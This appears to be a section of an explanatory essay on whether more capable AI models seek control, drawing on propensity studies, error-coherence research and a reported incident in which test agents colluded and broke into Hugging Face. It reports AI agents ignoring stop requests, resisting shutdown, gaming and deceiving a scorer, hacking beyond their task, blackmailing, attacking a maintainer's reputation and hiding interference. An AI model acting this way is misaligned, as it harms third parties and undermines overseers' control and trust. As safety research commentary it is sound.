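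Some agents verified a request to stop and then kept working. They usually explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 read that it had used 95 percent of its budget and must stop, it wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An employee might similarly try to finish an email after hearing that the office is closing.

### Do stronger models respond more to incentives?

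The broadest comparison of models comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated situations and collected more than 600,000 responses. In one situation, an AI assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI.

The researchers varied 12 features of these situations independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent that plans ahead for its own goals. These included a threat to replace the AI, a conflict between its goals and people's, and whether misbehaving would work. The other six should matter much less to such an agent. They included the date and the amount of irrelevant text, but also instructions to behave well or to act independently.

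Järviniemi and colleagues measured each effect by how much it changed the odds of misbehaviour. Odds are how often something happens divided by how often it doesn't, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent and a rise from 33 to 50 percent both roughly double them. Using odds lets the researchers compare effects on a model that rarely misbehaves with effects on one that often does.

The two groups of features had about the same influence overall, and the balance did not shift as models became more capable. If stronger models were becoming better at pursuing their own power, the strategic features should have influenced them more. The exception was a conflict between the AI's goals and people's, which did affect the stronger models more, though models of similar ability varied a lot.

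That exception fits instrumental convergence better than a drive to dominate, because an AI has a reason to work around people only when they want something different from what it wants. But it is one of several trends the researchers looked for, and they are less confident in their comparisons between models than in their results for each model.

### A wrong goal or a hot mess?

A takeover would require an AI to pursue the same unwanted goal through a long series of steps. Hägele and colleagues asked whether capable models fail in this consistent way or whether their failures are a "hot mess" that serves no goal. They split a model's error into two parts:

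error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose two AI systems should each keep a room at 20 degrees, and each uses two settings equally often.

| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 21 and 23 degrees | 20 and 22 degrees |
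| Bias² | 4 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Total error | 5 | 2 |
| Incoherence | 20% | 50% |

The second AI is more accurate than the first and no more erratic, but it is more incoherent because a smaller share of its error comes from aiming at the wrong temperature.

In every setting Hägele and colleagues examined, errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. As model size increased, the ability to identify the target improved faster than the ability to follow a long path towards it reliably.

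Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is useful evidence against the assumption that a more intelligent system must also be more single-minded. But most of their tests were exam questions and programming tasks with known answers, and getting a physics question wrong is very different from wanting power. They also believe the training goals for these tasks were sound, and they worry that consistent error could come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

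Variance is also easier to remove than bias, because averaging several independent answers reduces only the variance. With ten answers from the second AI, the variance falls from 1 to 0.1, which lowers the total error to 1.1 and the incoherence to about 9 percent. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent often can't average its actions, because it can't undo them. A group of agents that check one another's work could still correct many random mistakes while keeping a bad aim they all share.

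### What did the Hugging Face agents want?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators worked for METR, which tests AI systems independently, and for Redwood Research.

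Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they set out to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they could produce the right answers without doing the work. But they believed an automatic scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating, so hundreds of them spent days trying to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

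The agents did seek some control, including over other people's computers, but they sought it for the sake of a score. Højmark and colleagues describe a similar motive in their work on reward-seeking, published the same month. The agents also didn't put their own survival first. Some deliberately ended their runs, or risked failing their own tasks, to get information for the others. In a short summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they worked hard to deceive the scorer.

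LeCun's comment that the agents were doing what people had asked is therefore only partly right. They were pursuing the score people had set for them, but they also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. More than 90 percent of the agents already active on the message board still joined in. They thought it would help the group to cheat and were generally inclined to help one another.

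This incident is hard to reconcile with the view that capable AI is a hot mess. The agents made many mistakes, and some disabled their own machines, but as a group they pursued one unwanted aim for days. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a "major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The break-in has an obvious weakness as evidence about the intelligence gap because nobody gave weaker agents the same opportunity. They might have wanted to cheat just as much but been unable to break in. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model that the investigators could not test themselves. Roughly 5 percent of it came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly always stopped when Biyani and colleagues asked it to.

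The investigation was also limited. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential details, although the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without disclosing the removal. They had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI systems that often made mistakes. Their remit did not include how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse.

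### Apes, actors and interactive fiction

Researchers have misread clever behaviour before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people believed that apes would soon be talking. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it and that Nim mostly repeated signs until he got what he wanted.

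Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think AI researchers were making similar mistakes: relying on striking anecdotes, often omitting control conditions, and describing models as scheming or pretending when a more ordinary explanation would do. For example, nobody would worry if a model wavered after being told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. Many shutdown tests also give a model two conflicting instructions, and Summerfield and colleagues suspect that the results sound alarming mainly because of the story built around those instructions.

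This was a fair criticism of much of the work in 2025, and the research has since improved. Järviniemi and colleagues, at the same institute, set their questions in advance and varied each feature separately. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared useful shortcuts with useless ones. Both groups still found misbehaviour, but usually at much lower rates than in the blackmail scenario. The break-in at Hugging Face can't be dismissed as a cover story, since Hugging Face is a real company. But the investigators' account of the agents' motives depends partly on what the agents wrote while reasoning, which may not include everything that influenced them.

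Gary Marcus complains that AI researchers are creating "interactive fiction". On this view, a model that threatens an engineer is continuing a story about a threatened machine, and people are wrong to infer a desire from the threat. Summerfield and colleagues similarly note that an actor can play a gangster convincingly, and improvise in the part, without being willing to hurt anyone in real life.

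The usual reply is that a harmful action does harm whether or not the AI desires anything. Unlike an actor holding a prop gun, an AI agent playing a role may have real access, such as a working password. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that proposed a change to a piece of free software. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published an article attacking him to make him change his mind. The article put his reputation at risk whether the agent was angry or was playing an angry programmer.

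This reply is right about harm, but motive still matters. If models play whatever role the situation suggests, a more capable model will play a villain more effectively, so developers should be careful about which roles they offer it. In a different role, it would have no reason to seek control. But if a model keeps the same aim across situations, giving it a more pleasant role won't be enough. Marcus's view therefore counts against the idea that intelligence brings an intent to control, but much of the danger remains.

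### Why the trend is hard to read

Across these tests, misbehaviour doesn't rise steadily with ability. Some of the most capable models have the lowest rates, and which company made the model, how the instructions are worded and whether there is an approved way to finish the task all seem to matter more. These results count against the simplest form of the intent reading, in which a more intelligent system automatically seeks more control. They are weaker evidence that ability has no effect, because the companies with the most capable models have also improved their safety training.

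Better safety training can hide an increase in misbehavior caused by greater capability. Suppose a weak model misbehaves in 10 percent of runs, and a stronger one would misbehave in 30 percent without better safety training. If that training prevents nine out of ten of those cases, researchers would see the rate fall from 10 to 3 percent, even though greater capability tripled the underlying rate. To separate the two effects, researchers would need models of several sizes with the same safety training, or with none. Højmark and colleagues' versions of o3 had no safety training, but that study measured reward-seeking, which isn't the same as wanting control.

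Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of the runs where it said it was in a test. In one run by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a Gemini model wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." More capable models are presumably better at recognising tests, so their good results could be less trustworthy than those of weaker models.

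Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that secretly interfered with the laboratory's experiment, suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a negligible difference in so few runs. It may have seen less reason to hold back if it thought the situation was fictional.

Biyani and colleagues' results also give some reassurance. They based some tests on recorded conversations with real software developers, and outside judges found these much harder to identify as tests. If the strongest models had been stopping only because they recognized a test, they should have failed to stop more often in these conversations. Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never failed to stop in them.

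None of these tests gave a model a realistic chance of permanently taking control of anything important. The imaginary AI that values complying at 0.9 would pass nearly all of them, because it rebels only when it expects to succeed. If the finding that stronger models are more sensitive to conflicting goals holds up, that case becomes more worrying, because the finding suggests that ability makes a model more likely to act on a conflict it already has with people.
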